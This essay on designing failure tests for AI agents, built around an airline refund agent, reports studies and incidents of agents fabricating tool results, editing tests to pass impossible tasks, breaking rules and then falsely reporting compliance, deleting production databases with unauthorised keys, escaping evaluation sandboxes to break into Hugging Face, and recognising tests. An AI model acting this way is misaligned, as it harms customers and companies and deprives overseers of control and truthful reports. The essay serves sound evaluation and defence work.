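ToolFailBench counts an agent that invents a result without calling the tool under Tool-Skip, not Output-Fabrication. Two further models, which Soni left out of the main comparison, never made a valid tool call but sometimes worded their answers as if a tool had supplied the figures. The low Output-Fabrication rates therefore don't show that invention is rare. ToolFailBench's tools always work, so the results can't show what agents do when a tool is unavailable.

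Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested that more directly by showing six models a request and a tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a refusal of permission, and asking for a reply. People judged 3,600 replies. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% claimed a success that the model had no evidence for. Telling the model not to make unsupported claims lowered this to 9.3%. Requiring a report with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action lowered it to 0.8%.

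The 22.8% rate depends heavily on what the user asked for. Among the three models tested first, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, but near zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. A test of the airline's agent should therefore include a customer who insists on a yes or no to "Have you sent my money?" The report format might also make agents doubt real successes, since Zhu and colleagues did not test it with working tools.

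### Breaking a stated limit

To study unauthorised action, researchers build tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a limit. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* with coding tasks that each had a written description and a set of unit tests. They altered the tests to contradict the description, by changing one expected answer or adding a check that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed must have broken its instructions.

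On impossible tasks based on real software bugs, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected answer in the tests had been changed and 54% when the tests contained conflicting checks. It passed 2.9% of shorter programming puzzles with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest. On the bug-based tasks, agents cheated more when the original task was easy than when it was hard, so lack of skill was probably not the main reason they cheated. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Carlini works at Anthropic, which supported the study and made three of the eight models tested.

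Workplace rules are often less prominent than an instruction not to edit a test. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios set in fictional organisations, where a user hands over a task and leaves. The agent can finish the task only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift, for example by releasing a payment that still needs a second signature. It can instead do part of the work and report back.

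Lee and colleagues put the rule either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task pointed to. In half of these runs, they also added *persistence*: instructions to keep going until the task was finished, and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped. On average, 12 open models broke the rule this often:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
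|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Models varied widely around the averages. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Half of the extra violations happened before the agent had received any reminder, so the opening instructions were enough to cause them.

The agents had almost always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. In 89% of a smaller sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

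Not all of the violations were deliberate. A language-model judge examined 178 violations of either kind of rule that occurred only with persistence. Most often, in 52 runs, the agent used an emergency option after the normal route had failed, although the conditions for using it did not apply. In another 37 runs, the agent broke the rule by mistake or while trying something out.

Defences against attacks may be one reason agents give less weight to a document than to a user. Developers train models to put the user's instructions above text in documents and tool results, so that an attacker can't take control by planting a command there. As *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out, that text can also contain a legitimate safety rule. An airline's agent could therefore correctly ignore planted instructions but also ignore the refund limit in the staff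 manual. Testers should try the same rule in a user's message and in a document.

An agent can also lose track of a restriction partway through a task. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent told to plan how to restore an earlier version of some software, but not to carry out the plan. If a trial run fails, the agent should report the problem and wait. In the paper's case studies, matched runs took the same early steps and diverged only after the restriction was no longer in one agent's context. A harness that shortens conversations has to preserve such restrictions.

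### What reduced the violations

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* also tested whether a user's involvement makes a difference. In one of its three tasks, the agent must shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it can do only by deleting records the organisation is legally required to keep. Persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models, and from zero to 27.1% in the one commercial model. The researchers then added scripted users with different attitudes.

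Several changes lowered the violation rate in this study and in ImpossibleBench, including these:

| Change | Models | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can flag the task for a person and stop | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same option | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Stricter instructions on short coding puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| A user asks the agent to justify each step | Three open models | 68.8% | 41.7% |
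| The agent keeps notes on the basis for each decision | Three models | 51.4% | 35.4% |

None of these changes worked equally well everywhere. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On the larger coding tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate of rule-breaking only from 66% to 54%. One of the three models required to keep notes did so in every run but still broke the rules just as often as before.

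When the scripted user asked no questions, said they trusted the agent, and told it to keep going, the three open models broke the rule in 65.3% of runs, about as often as with no user. An airline that has staff approve each step should therefore test the agent with a reviewer who approves everything.

Removing the opportunity is more reliable where practical. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the agents read but not change the tests preserved ordinary performance but prevented only the simplest form of cheating. In the refund example, the payment service could apply the $50 limit to the total paid on a booking, so it would reject a second $30 payment.

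These experiments leave out the strongest current models. Unfinished-Bench tested only open models, and *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* included a single commercial model. The rates are better evidence of which conditions increase violations than of how often a particular product will break a rule.

### Whether an ordinary error came first

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community founded by Jason Lemkin. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

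It is unclear whether an ordinary error triggered the deletion. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the agent said afterwards it had panicked in response to queries that returned nothing. But a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, and this agent seems to have been unreliable in other ways. The Stack reports that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent's statement that it could not undo the deletion, although Replit's documentation described a way to restore earlier versions, including database changes.

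A case from April 2026 offers stronger evidence of an earlier error. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details did not match. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent then found a more powerful access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The infrastructure provider, Railway, helped the company recover, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

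If Crane's account is right, an ordinary access error came first. A tester could recreate the situation with a copy of the system and harmless data. The tester would give the agent login details that don't work and leave a key within reach that the agent has no permission to use. The agent should report the failed login and leave the key alone.

An agent can also reach a dead end because a task is too hard. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several causes, including that agents rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents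 discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

This incident is better documented than the other two because two independent research firms also published reports on it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The 93% is a good reason to give agents a legitimate way to stop. It doesn't prove that impossibility caused the break-in, because agents also spend longer on hard tasks and have more time to find such a board.

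### Why a test must credit a safe stop

Many tests would mark the wrong behaviour as correct. A test that checks only whether the customer received $60 would pass the agent that paid her $30 twice and fail the one that stopped safely. A test that checks only the closing message would also pass the agent that invented a refund.

This effect was large in Gurram's results. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on a text comparison that looked for words from a reference answer. It scored 5.6% when a program checked the tool calls in the same runs, because it had seldom used a tool and had fabricated about half of its answers. Fabrication can also look like resilience in a fault-injection test, because an agent that never calls its tools can't be misled by a fault in them. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash had appeared to reject 95% of injected errors.

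The same problem can arise in training. Search-R1, another agent in *Search Engines Never Say No*, was trained with a reward that never gave credit for answering "unknown". It declined fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions, even when the search tool refused. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Impossible tasks make some of the scoring easier, because if the only way to finish is to break a rule, every completed run is a violation and nobody has to judge the agent's motives. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to find cheating by reading records of the larger coding tasks, the models caught only 42% to 65% of it.

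However, an agent that fails to finish a task may still have disobeyed. *ScopeBench* (2026), which sets agents tasks they can complete only by going beyond their authorised scope, makes this point about its own scores. If the airline's agent requests two payments of $30 and the service rejects the second, the customer doesn't have her $60, but the agent still tried to get around the limit. The tester therefore has to check every attempted call as well as the final records.

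Testers should also check the agent's final report. The judge examined 178 violations for Unfinished-Bench. In their final reports, agents falsely claimed compliance in 60 of these cases and disclosed the violation in only 67. In most of the others, they described the action without saying that it broke a rule. In a test with a blocked refund, the agent should pass only if it pays nothing beyond its authority and tells the customer what has happened and what the airline still owes her.

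### Solvable twins

Giving credit for stopping could reward agents that give up too easily. An agent that refused every request would get full marks on a set of impossible tasks. To prevent this, the tester can pair each impossible task with a *solvable twin*, a version that is the same except that the agent can finish it within the rules:

| Impossible version | Solvable twin |
|---|---|
| The refund tool is missing | The refund tool is available |
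| The refund is $60 and the limit is $50 | The refund is $60 and the limit is $100 |
| No booking has the number the customer gives | A booking has that number |

When each impossible task has a solvable twin, an agent that always stops fails the twin, and an agent that always pushes ahead fails the impossible version. The request should be worded the same in both, so that the agent has to discover the obstacle from its tools.

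Unfinished-Bench uses twin tasks to help distinguish models that obey a rule from models that fail to act. The twins have no rule against the action and include a circumstance that permits it. Without persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 0.5% of the rules in documents but took the permitted action in 94.3% of the twins, so it was not simply refusing to act. gpt-oss-20b acted in only 63.9% of the twins and often used no work tool at all, so it may have appeared to obey some rules only because it never got far enough to break them.

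Designers have to confirm that the impossible version of a task is impossible and that its twin can be solved. For the larger coding tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the known correct solution and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. This led them to remove 8.8% of the versions with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with conflicting checks. They also removed tasks whose known solution did not work in their test environment.

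On the twins, the tester should record whether the agent decided to go ahead separately from whether it succeeded. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) treats feasibility as a property of the task, so an agent can be right to attempt a feasible task and still fail at it. For example, if the airline's agent tries to pay a permitted refund but enters the wrong amount, it has made an error without giving up.

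Testers can also vary whether the agent has a permitted alternative. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) has 575 examples with all the necessary tools and 575 with a tool unavailable. In 261 of the examples with an unavailable tool, a person could do the tool's job. In the refund example, the tester could make a supervisor available in one version and absent in another. The agent should pass the case to the supervisor if one is available and stop otherwise.

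Most real requests are possible, so it matters to report how often an agent wrongly refuses those separately from how often it fails to refuse impossible ones. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) tested ways for an agent to refuse instructions about buttons and other screen elements that do not exist. The best method at refusing impossible instructions refused 78.0% of them. Another refused only 68.5%, but it wrongly refused 3.3% of possible instructions, the lowest rate among the methods.

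If an airline's agent had that second pair of rates and 10 of every 1,000 requests were impossible, it would correctly refuse about 7 of those 10 and wrongly refuse about 33 of the other 990. A single average from a test with equal numbers of possible and impossible requests would hide how far wrong refusals outnumber correct ones. The airline might reasonably accept some unnecessary refusals for refunds, where a mistake costs money, but far fewer for questions about departure times.

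Giving agents a way to stop need not make them much less useful. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a person, GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less on the impossible tasks, and performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

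## Designing and scoring a programme of failure tests

An airline could think of more failure tests for its booking agent than it could run. It has to choose which faults to cause and how often, and decide beforehand what counts as a pass.

### From an inventory to a ranked list

Designing the programme starts with listing the agent's components and the changes that are hard to undo. The booking agent's components are its three tools and the harness around them. A refund is almost irreversible, and a flight change is only partly reversible. A look-up changes nothing, but the agent relies on it for both refunds and flight changes.

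The next step is to list what can go wrong with each component. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* sorts failures into broken components, breakdowns in coordination between agents, and disruptions to the business process, and recommends a named owner for each group. Teams most often miss business-process disruptions because every program is still working when they happen. For example, the supervisor who approves large refunds may be away until Monday.

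The airline then ranks the faults by likelihood and harm. Suppose its logs and its engineers' estimates give these figures for 100,000 conversations:

| Fault | Times it occurs | Loss each time if mishandled | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service down | 500 | $5 of staff time | $2,500 |
| Stale fare | 200 | $40 overpaid | $8,000 |
| Refund paid, confirmation lost | 50 | $60 paid twice | $3,000 |
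| Refund tool withdrawn | 10 | $5 of staff time | $50 |

Outages are the most common fault, but the stale fare could cost three times as much. These estimates are worst cases, because the agent will handle some of the faults correctly. Once the first tests show how often the agent mishandles each fault, the airline can multiply each estimate by that share and rank the list again.

This arithmetic is unreliable for rare disasters, such as an agent deleting the booking database, because it multiplies a guessed probability by a huge loss. It is safer to test any failure that could destroy records, whatever its rank.

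Each fault also needs an injection point. The tester can choose one from the tool results in a successful run or from the list of the harness's error handlers. For a refund, the tester needs at least one point before the money moves and one after.

### Fewer combinations

Suppose the airline tests six types of fault: an error message, a timeout, a missing tool, an incomplete result, a plausible wrong result, and a refusal under a rule. Each can affect any of the three tools and can be transient, intermittent or permanent, which makes 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 cells. Testing each cell ten times would take 540 runs, and testing each 300 times would take 16,200. The designers would drop a few cells that make no sense, such as a $50 limit that disappears after one call, but this example keeps all 54 to simplify the arithmetic.

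Four other conditions matter too. The customer's request may be plain or rambling, and she may or may not insist on a yes-or-no answer. A supervisor may be available or absent, and the conversation may be short or close to the model's limit. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, bringing the total to 864.

*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of tests needed by covering every pair of conditions, or every triple, instead of every full combination. This works because a single test covers many pairs at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a program that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser and other components. Ten tests cover every pair. In another example, a word processor has ten on-off settings, giving 1,024 combinations, and 13 tests cover every triple.

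For the booking agent, 18 tests are enough to cover every pair of tool, fault and persistence:

| | Look-up tool | Change tool | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Timeout | Intermittent | Permanent | Transient |
| Missing tool | Permanent | Transient | Intermittent |
| Incomplete result | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Wrong result | Intermittent | Permanent | Transient |
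| Refusal | Permanent | Transient | Intermittent |

The 18 tests cover every pair of fault and tool, fault and persistence, and tool and persistence. Fewer tests would not be enough, because there are 18 pairs of tool and fault and each test contains only one. With a suitable arrangement, the same 18 tests also cover every pair that involves the other four conditions. Covering every combination of values for any three of the seven conditions takes 54 tests, down from the original total of 864.

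Running fewer tests can leave some failures undetected. The table includes a refund timeout that clears after one call but not one that persists, so these tests would miss an agent that mishandles only persistent refund timeouts. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs of conditions may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. In one NASA system, a single condition triggered 67% of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%.

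The number of tests grows much faster with the number of values per condition than with the number of conditions. NIST says the number is roughly proportional to *v*<sup>*t*</sup> log *n*, for *n* conditions with *v* values each, when the tests cover every group of *t* conditions. The airline can therefore add another yes-or-no condition with few extra tests, but if it splits its six fault types into twelve, it needs at least 36 tests to cover the pairs.

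Programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), can build these sets and leave out impossible combinations. Covering every pair may not be worth the extra tests. *SeqTG* (2026) found that with two common programs, the final 10% of pairs took about 40% of the tests. An airline short of money could run the tests with the highest-ranked faults first and stop before the end.

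Each test also needs a customer request, and the best way to choose requests depends on whether the airline wants to estimate the agent's success rate or find failures. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of picking a subset of tasks from ten agent benchmarks. For one coding agent, picking 100 of 500 tasks from across the task categories gave an estimate within 0.8 percentage points of the full success rate and cut the cost from $225 to $47. Having a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest was better for finding failures, as the agent failed 53.0% of those tasks and 27.4% of a random selection. The airline should keep the two sets of requests separate, because a failure rate from deliberately hard requests would make the agent look worse than it is. The benchmark tasks had no injected faults, so the figures may differ in failure tests.

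### How many runs

Testers who inject faults at random have to distinguish the rate per call from the rate per task. With a 10% chance of a fault on each call, the chance that a ten-call task has at least one is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.65

or 65%. If the agent mishandles one fault in ten, and any mishandled fault spoils the task, then about 1% of calls go wrong and nearly 10% of ten-call tasks fail.

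One run of each test is not enough, because agents' scores vary so much between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each on the same benchmark, and an agent's overall score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

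A run of successes can also be misleading. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
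| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If every run passes, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 50 runs for a test of the whole agent and 50 to 100 for adversarial tests. That is enough to find common mistakes, but an agent that passes all 50 runs could still mishandle one refund outage in 17.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same request are only partly independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 12 requests with 25 runs each, and the agent either handles a given request every time or fails every time. The airline then has evidence about only 12 requests, and the agent could still be failing on up to 22% of the requests that customers make. Kraishan's analysis of quiet faults allows for this by treating runs of the same task as a group.

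Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. That figure applies to a fall from 90% to 80% when the old rate is already known. If the airline has to measure both versions, the standard formula gives about 210 runs of each.

Running each of 50 scenarios 100 times takes 5,000 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that this would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model. But the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's experiments cost $227, or about three cents each, so the cost depends heavily on the agent and the task.

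Testers can save money by checking results as they arrive. If the agent pays twice in eight of the first ten runs, there is no point in doing another 290. A *sequential test* sets rules in advance for when the results are clear enough to stop, because a tester who stops whenever the results look good will pass too many bad agents. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. Bhardwaj also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there isn't enough evidence to pass or fail the agent.

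For the booking agent, a reasonable first plan might be ten runs of each of the 18 pair tests, 300 runs of each of the six highest-ranked cells, and 300 runs without faults. These 2,280 runs would cost about $70 at three cents each, or $11,400 to $34,200 at $5 to $15 each.

### Comparison with fault-free runs

An agent that fails during an outage might have failed anyway. The tester therefore runs each request both with and without the fault, keeping everything else the same. Suppose 100 such pairs give these results:

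| | Succeeds with the fault | Fails with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without it** | 70 | 15 |
| **Fails without it** | 5 | 10 |

The success rate falls from 85% without the fault to 75% with it. In 80 of the 100 pairs, both runs ended alike, so the evidence for a real decline comes from the other 20. Of these, 15 succeeded only without the fault and 5 only with it. If the fault made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

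The five pairs that succeeded only with the fault show why a single clean run is a poor standard. In Kraishan's trials, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, with rates ranging from 41.7% for the least consistent model to 84.4% for the most consistent. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a clean run. This is less than four points below the fault-free rate, a gap that could easily be chance, but it would look like a 40-point loss if clean runs were assumed to always match. A missing tool lowered the match rate to 39.9%, the only clear effect among the four faults.

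When the airline compares two versions of its agent, both should also encounter the same faults. Suresh Babu and Agrawal fixed the schedule of faults in advance and used it to test every version of their harness.

Some runs never reach the fault they were meant to test. In Kraishan's trials, timeouts occurred in 99% of the runs meant to have one, but the missing tool affected only 71% of its runs, because the agent often did not call it. Including the other 29% in the failure rate makes the agent look more resilient than it is. If 71 of 100 runs reach the fault and the agent mishandles 30 of them, the failure rate is 42% among the runs that reached the fault, but 30% if the tester counts all 100.

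Leaving out runs where the planned fault never occurred can also hide a problem. If an agent invents refunds without calling the refund tool, a fault planned for that tool never occurs, so the fabrications are left out of the results. The tester should report how many runs were meant to have a fault, how many did, and how the others ended.

### Repetition, rewording and faults together

Gupta proposes measuring three kinds of stress at once with a *reliability surface*, *R*(*k*, ε, λ). This is the average chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of a task when the tester rewords the request with intensity ε and injects faults with intensity λ. Plotting this chance against all three shows where an agent starts to break down and whether rewording and faults do more damage together than separately.

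Gupta reworded requests lightly by swapping synonyms, date formats and the order of requirements, and more heavily by adding irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The correct final state stays the same, so the tester can reuse the same check. For example, "Move QX47 to Thursday" and "My sister's visiting on Tuesday, so could I fly two days later?" should leave identical bookings. Testers call a rule like this, that rewording a request shouldn't change the result, a *metamorphic relation*. Such rules are useful when nobody can specify the right output but testers know how two outputs should be related.

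The published surface covers only two runs per task, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with no rewording or faults to 84.0% with the highest level of both. Gupta also writes that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, which is more than the 13-point drop the experiment measured.

The same λ can also make a fault more likely in some tasks than in others, because tasks differ in how many calls they make. At the level Gupta used, each call had a 17.5% chance of a fault. Scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 calls and travel tasks 5.4, so about a third of scheduling tasks and two thirds of travel tasks would have at least one fault. λ also combines timeouts, which a retry can fix, with stale data, which a retry can't. An airline that adopts the surface would learn more by plotting a separate one for each type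 of fault.

### Sorting the outcomes

For a $60 refund, or a $20 one in the stale-fare case, the tester could sort runs into these classes:

| Outcome | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| Recovery | One correct refund, and an accurate message |
| Safe stop | No refund, and a message that the airline still owes the money |
| Unnoticed wrong result | A $60 refund based on the stale fare, when the airline owed $20 |
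| Duplicate or partial change | Two refunds, or a moved flight and an unpaid refund that the agent doesn't mention |
| Fabrication | A receipt number that no tool returned |
| Unauthorised action | Two payments of $30 to get around the $50 limit, even if the service blocked one |
| Endless repetition | The same request until the run reaches its limit |

A run can belong to several classes, such as when an agent pays twice and then invents a receipt. The tester should record every class that applies and use the most serious one for the headline count. The tester should also use solvable twins to separate safe stops where the agent could have recovered from those where it couldn't.

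Endless repetition needs a careful definition. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the fault type, but made the identical request that many times in a row after fewer than 2%. A detector that looks only for identical calls would miss nearly all of these repeated tool calls, while one that flags every repeated tool would also flag sensible retries with corrected arguments. Reaching the call limit is weak evidence of endless repetition by itself, because 23.2% of fault-free runs also reached it.

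The choice of denominator can make an agent look better than it is. Suresh Babu and Agrawal define the recovery rate as the share of *detected* failures that the system recovers from. If an agent encounters 100 quiet faults, detects 20, recovers from all 20, and gives wrong answers in the other 80 runs, its recovery rate is 100%. Their second measure, the share of completed outputs that are wrong and undetected, is 80%, so the airline needs both measures.

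Averaging across outcomes can also hide rare but severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation by severity (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high) but keep the result out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time would otherwise look excellent. The airline could likewise refuse to release any agent that takes an unauthorised action in testing, however well it does otherwise, and set ordinary thresholds for less serious outcomes.

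### Records first, judges second

Kuhn and colleagues point out that 1,000 test inputs are of little help if nobody can determine the right output for each. For a booking agent, the most dependable way to judge the outcome is with a program that reads the stored records and the log of attempted calls.

Such checks can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 τ-bench airline tasks that had problems such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, and agents' accuracy was considerably higher on the remaining 26. Wrong keys also distorted other measures. For example, an agent that was rightly confident in a correct solution looked overconfident because the key marked the solution wrong. Before using a new check, the tester should run it on a scripted correct solution and on a scripted example of each bad outcome.

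Records alone can't show whether the agent told the customer the truth. A language model can act as judge if it is asked a narrow question, such as "Does this message say that the refund has gone through?" A program can then compare the answer with the payment records. A broad question, such as "Did the agent behave well?", leaves too much to the model's discretion.

Kraishan's judge shows how much a judge's reliability depends on the question it is asked. It first had to decide whether an agent had ignored a problem, acknowledged it, or noticed it and explained it away. Its agreement with a human, corrected for chance, was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging the last two categories raised this to 0.69. The raw agreement was then 86%, but about 55% would be expected by chance.

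To validate a judge, the airline could do the following:

1. Draw a random sample from every type of fault and from the fault-free runs, with extra examples of rare outcomes.
2. Have two people label the sample independently, without seeing the judge's answers or whether there was a fault.
3. Measure how often the judge misses a real problem and how often it reports a false one.
4. Repeat the check after any change to the judge's model or instructions.

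The airline can use the judge's two error rates to estimate the real share of false closing messages. Suppose the judge flags 12% of messages as false, catching 80% of the false ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the true ones. The real share is then about (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 9%. If people disagree with each other about which messages are false, the airline should rewrite the question before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

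### Realistic faults

Injected faults are useful only if they resemble the faults that occur in real use. The airline can copy the wording, delays and data formats of past errors from its logs. It should also keep each fault consistent with everything else the agent can see. If the refund tool reports an outage while the payment service's status page shows no problem, the agent faces a contradiction that a real outage might not produce.

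To find quiet faults, which the logs mostly miss, the airline can ask the staff who handle complaints. The people who run the payment service may be able to suggest faults that haven't happened yet. AWS also suggests testing changes to the format of incoming data, late approvals, and rejections by other departments' systems, any of which might not appear in an error log.

The best mix of faults for testing can differ from the mix that occurs in service. Lost refund confirmations may be rare, but the airline needs hundreds of test runs that include one to learn how the agent responds. It can test each fault as often as necessary, then weight the results by how often the fault occurs in service. If the agent issues a duplicate refund in 10% of the runs with a lost confirmation, and confirmations are lost in 50 of every 100,000 real conversations, the airline should expect about five duplicate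 refunds per 100,000 conversations.

### Whether the agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test might behave more carefully than it would with a customer, or less carefully if it concludes that the money isn't real.

Models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records as one or the other. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best in its family. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work.

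A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some safety tests. The evidence on whether such awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested, saying so has little effect on what they do. But it also describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, so awareness and behaviour can be linked. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable.

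Most of this work concerns tests of a model's values or skills. A test involving a refund outage gives a model less reason to behave strategically than a test of whether it would deceive its developers. I would therefore guess that failure tests are distorted less when the model recognises that it is being tested.

The airline can check whether the model recognises its tests by mixing their transcripts with real conversations and asking the model which are which. If the model does little better than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain the results. If it does much better, the airline should look for giveaways such as customers called "Test User", prices that are always round numbers, or three outages in one conversation. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a real conversation seemed also depended on which model had produced it, so the real and test transcripts should come from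 the same model.

Testers can also search each run for signs that the agent suspected a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses a language model to score transcripts for remarks such as "this might be a test", including hedged ones. The airline could report its results with and without the runs that contain such remarks. The search can miss some runs, however, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

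### Staged and live injection

Most failure tests belong in a copy of the system. Gupta advises injecting faults only in testing before deployment. According to AWS, a test environment shared with other teams catches new problems faster, while a separate one limits the damage when testers try something unfamiliar. Tests of duplicate refunds or deleted records should start in a separate environment.

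A few live experiments of the kind that Netflix runs seem acceptable to me if the airline meets all of these conditions:

- The agent has already passed the same test in a copy.
- Even the worst plausible response would be cheap and easy to reverse.
- The fault affects a small share of conversations, and the experiment ends automatically if refunds or complaints move outside set limits.
- Someone with authority over the service has approved it, and staff are ready to put things right for any customer who loses out.

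Delaying the look-up tool by two seconds in 1% of conversations would qualify. Feeding the agent a false fare would not, because the customer could make plans based on the answer. Discarding the confirmation of a real refund would not qualify either.

A safer option is to copy real requests to a second agent whose tools write only to a test database. The tester can then inject any fault without affecting customers. But the customer is replying to the live agent, so the copied conversation stops making sense once the two agents respond differently.

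### From incident to regression test

AWS recommends turning production incidents into tests that run whenever the agent changes, and blocking a release if the results get worse. Suppose an accountant discovers that the airline overpaid a customer by $40 because of a stale fare. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Save the conversation, the tool results and the state of the records, and remove the customer's personal details.
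2. Recreate the fault in a copy and run the unchanged agent until the overpayment happens again. This shows that the test can fail, and roughly how often.
3. Write a check on the records, such as that payments minus refunds equal the fare.
4. Fix the cache, the harness or the agent, and run the test again.
5. Add close variations, such as a stale departure time or a stale passenger list, so that the team doesn't fix only this one case.

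The rate from step 2 determines how many runs step 4 needs. If the original agent overpaid in half the runs, five successes in a row would be good evidence of an improvement, since the original agent would manage that only 3% of the time. If it overpaid in one run out of 50, the team would need about 150 successes in a row.

The test set will grow, and running all of it after every small change may cost too much. Bhardwaj suggests applying new checks to recorded runs, which requires no new model calls. If the airline adds a rule about payments and refunds, it can check last month's recorded tests for violations. Old recordings can't show how a new model would behave, though, so the airline needs to rerun the tests when it changes models.

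### What coverage can claim

A critic could object that a coverage figure gives false confidence, because nobody can list every way an agent might fail. Even testing every combination of four to six conditions gives "no guarantee of finding all defects", according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*.

Coverage supports a narrower claim, that the airline has tested every pair of seven listed conditions ten times each and can report what happened. That is much better than a few tests that an engineer happened to think of, and readers can see which conditions are missing. As Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues note, any set of tests covers some share of the combinations, so the airline can also measure the coverage of the tests it has built up from incidents and fill the gaps.

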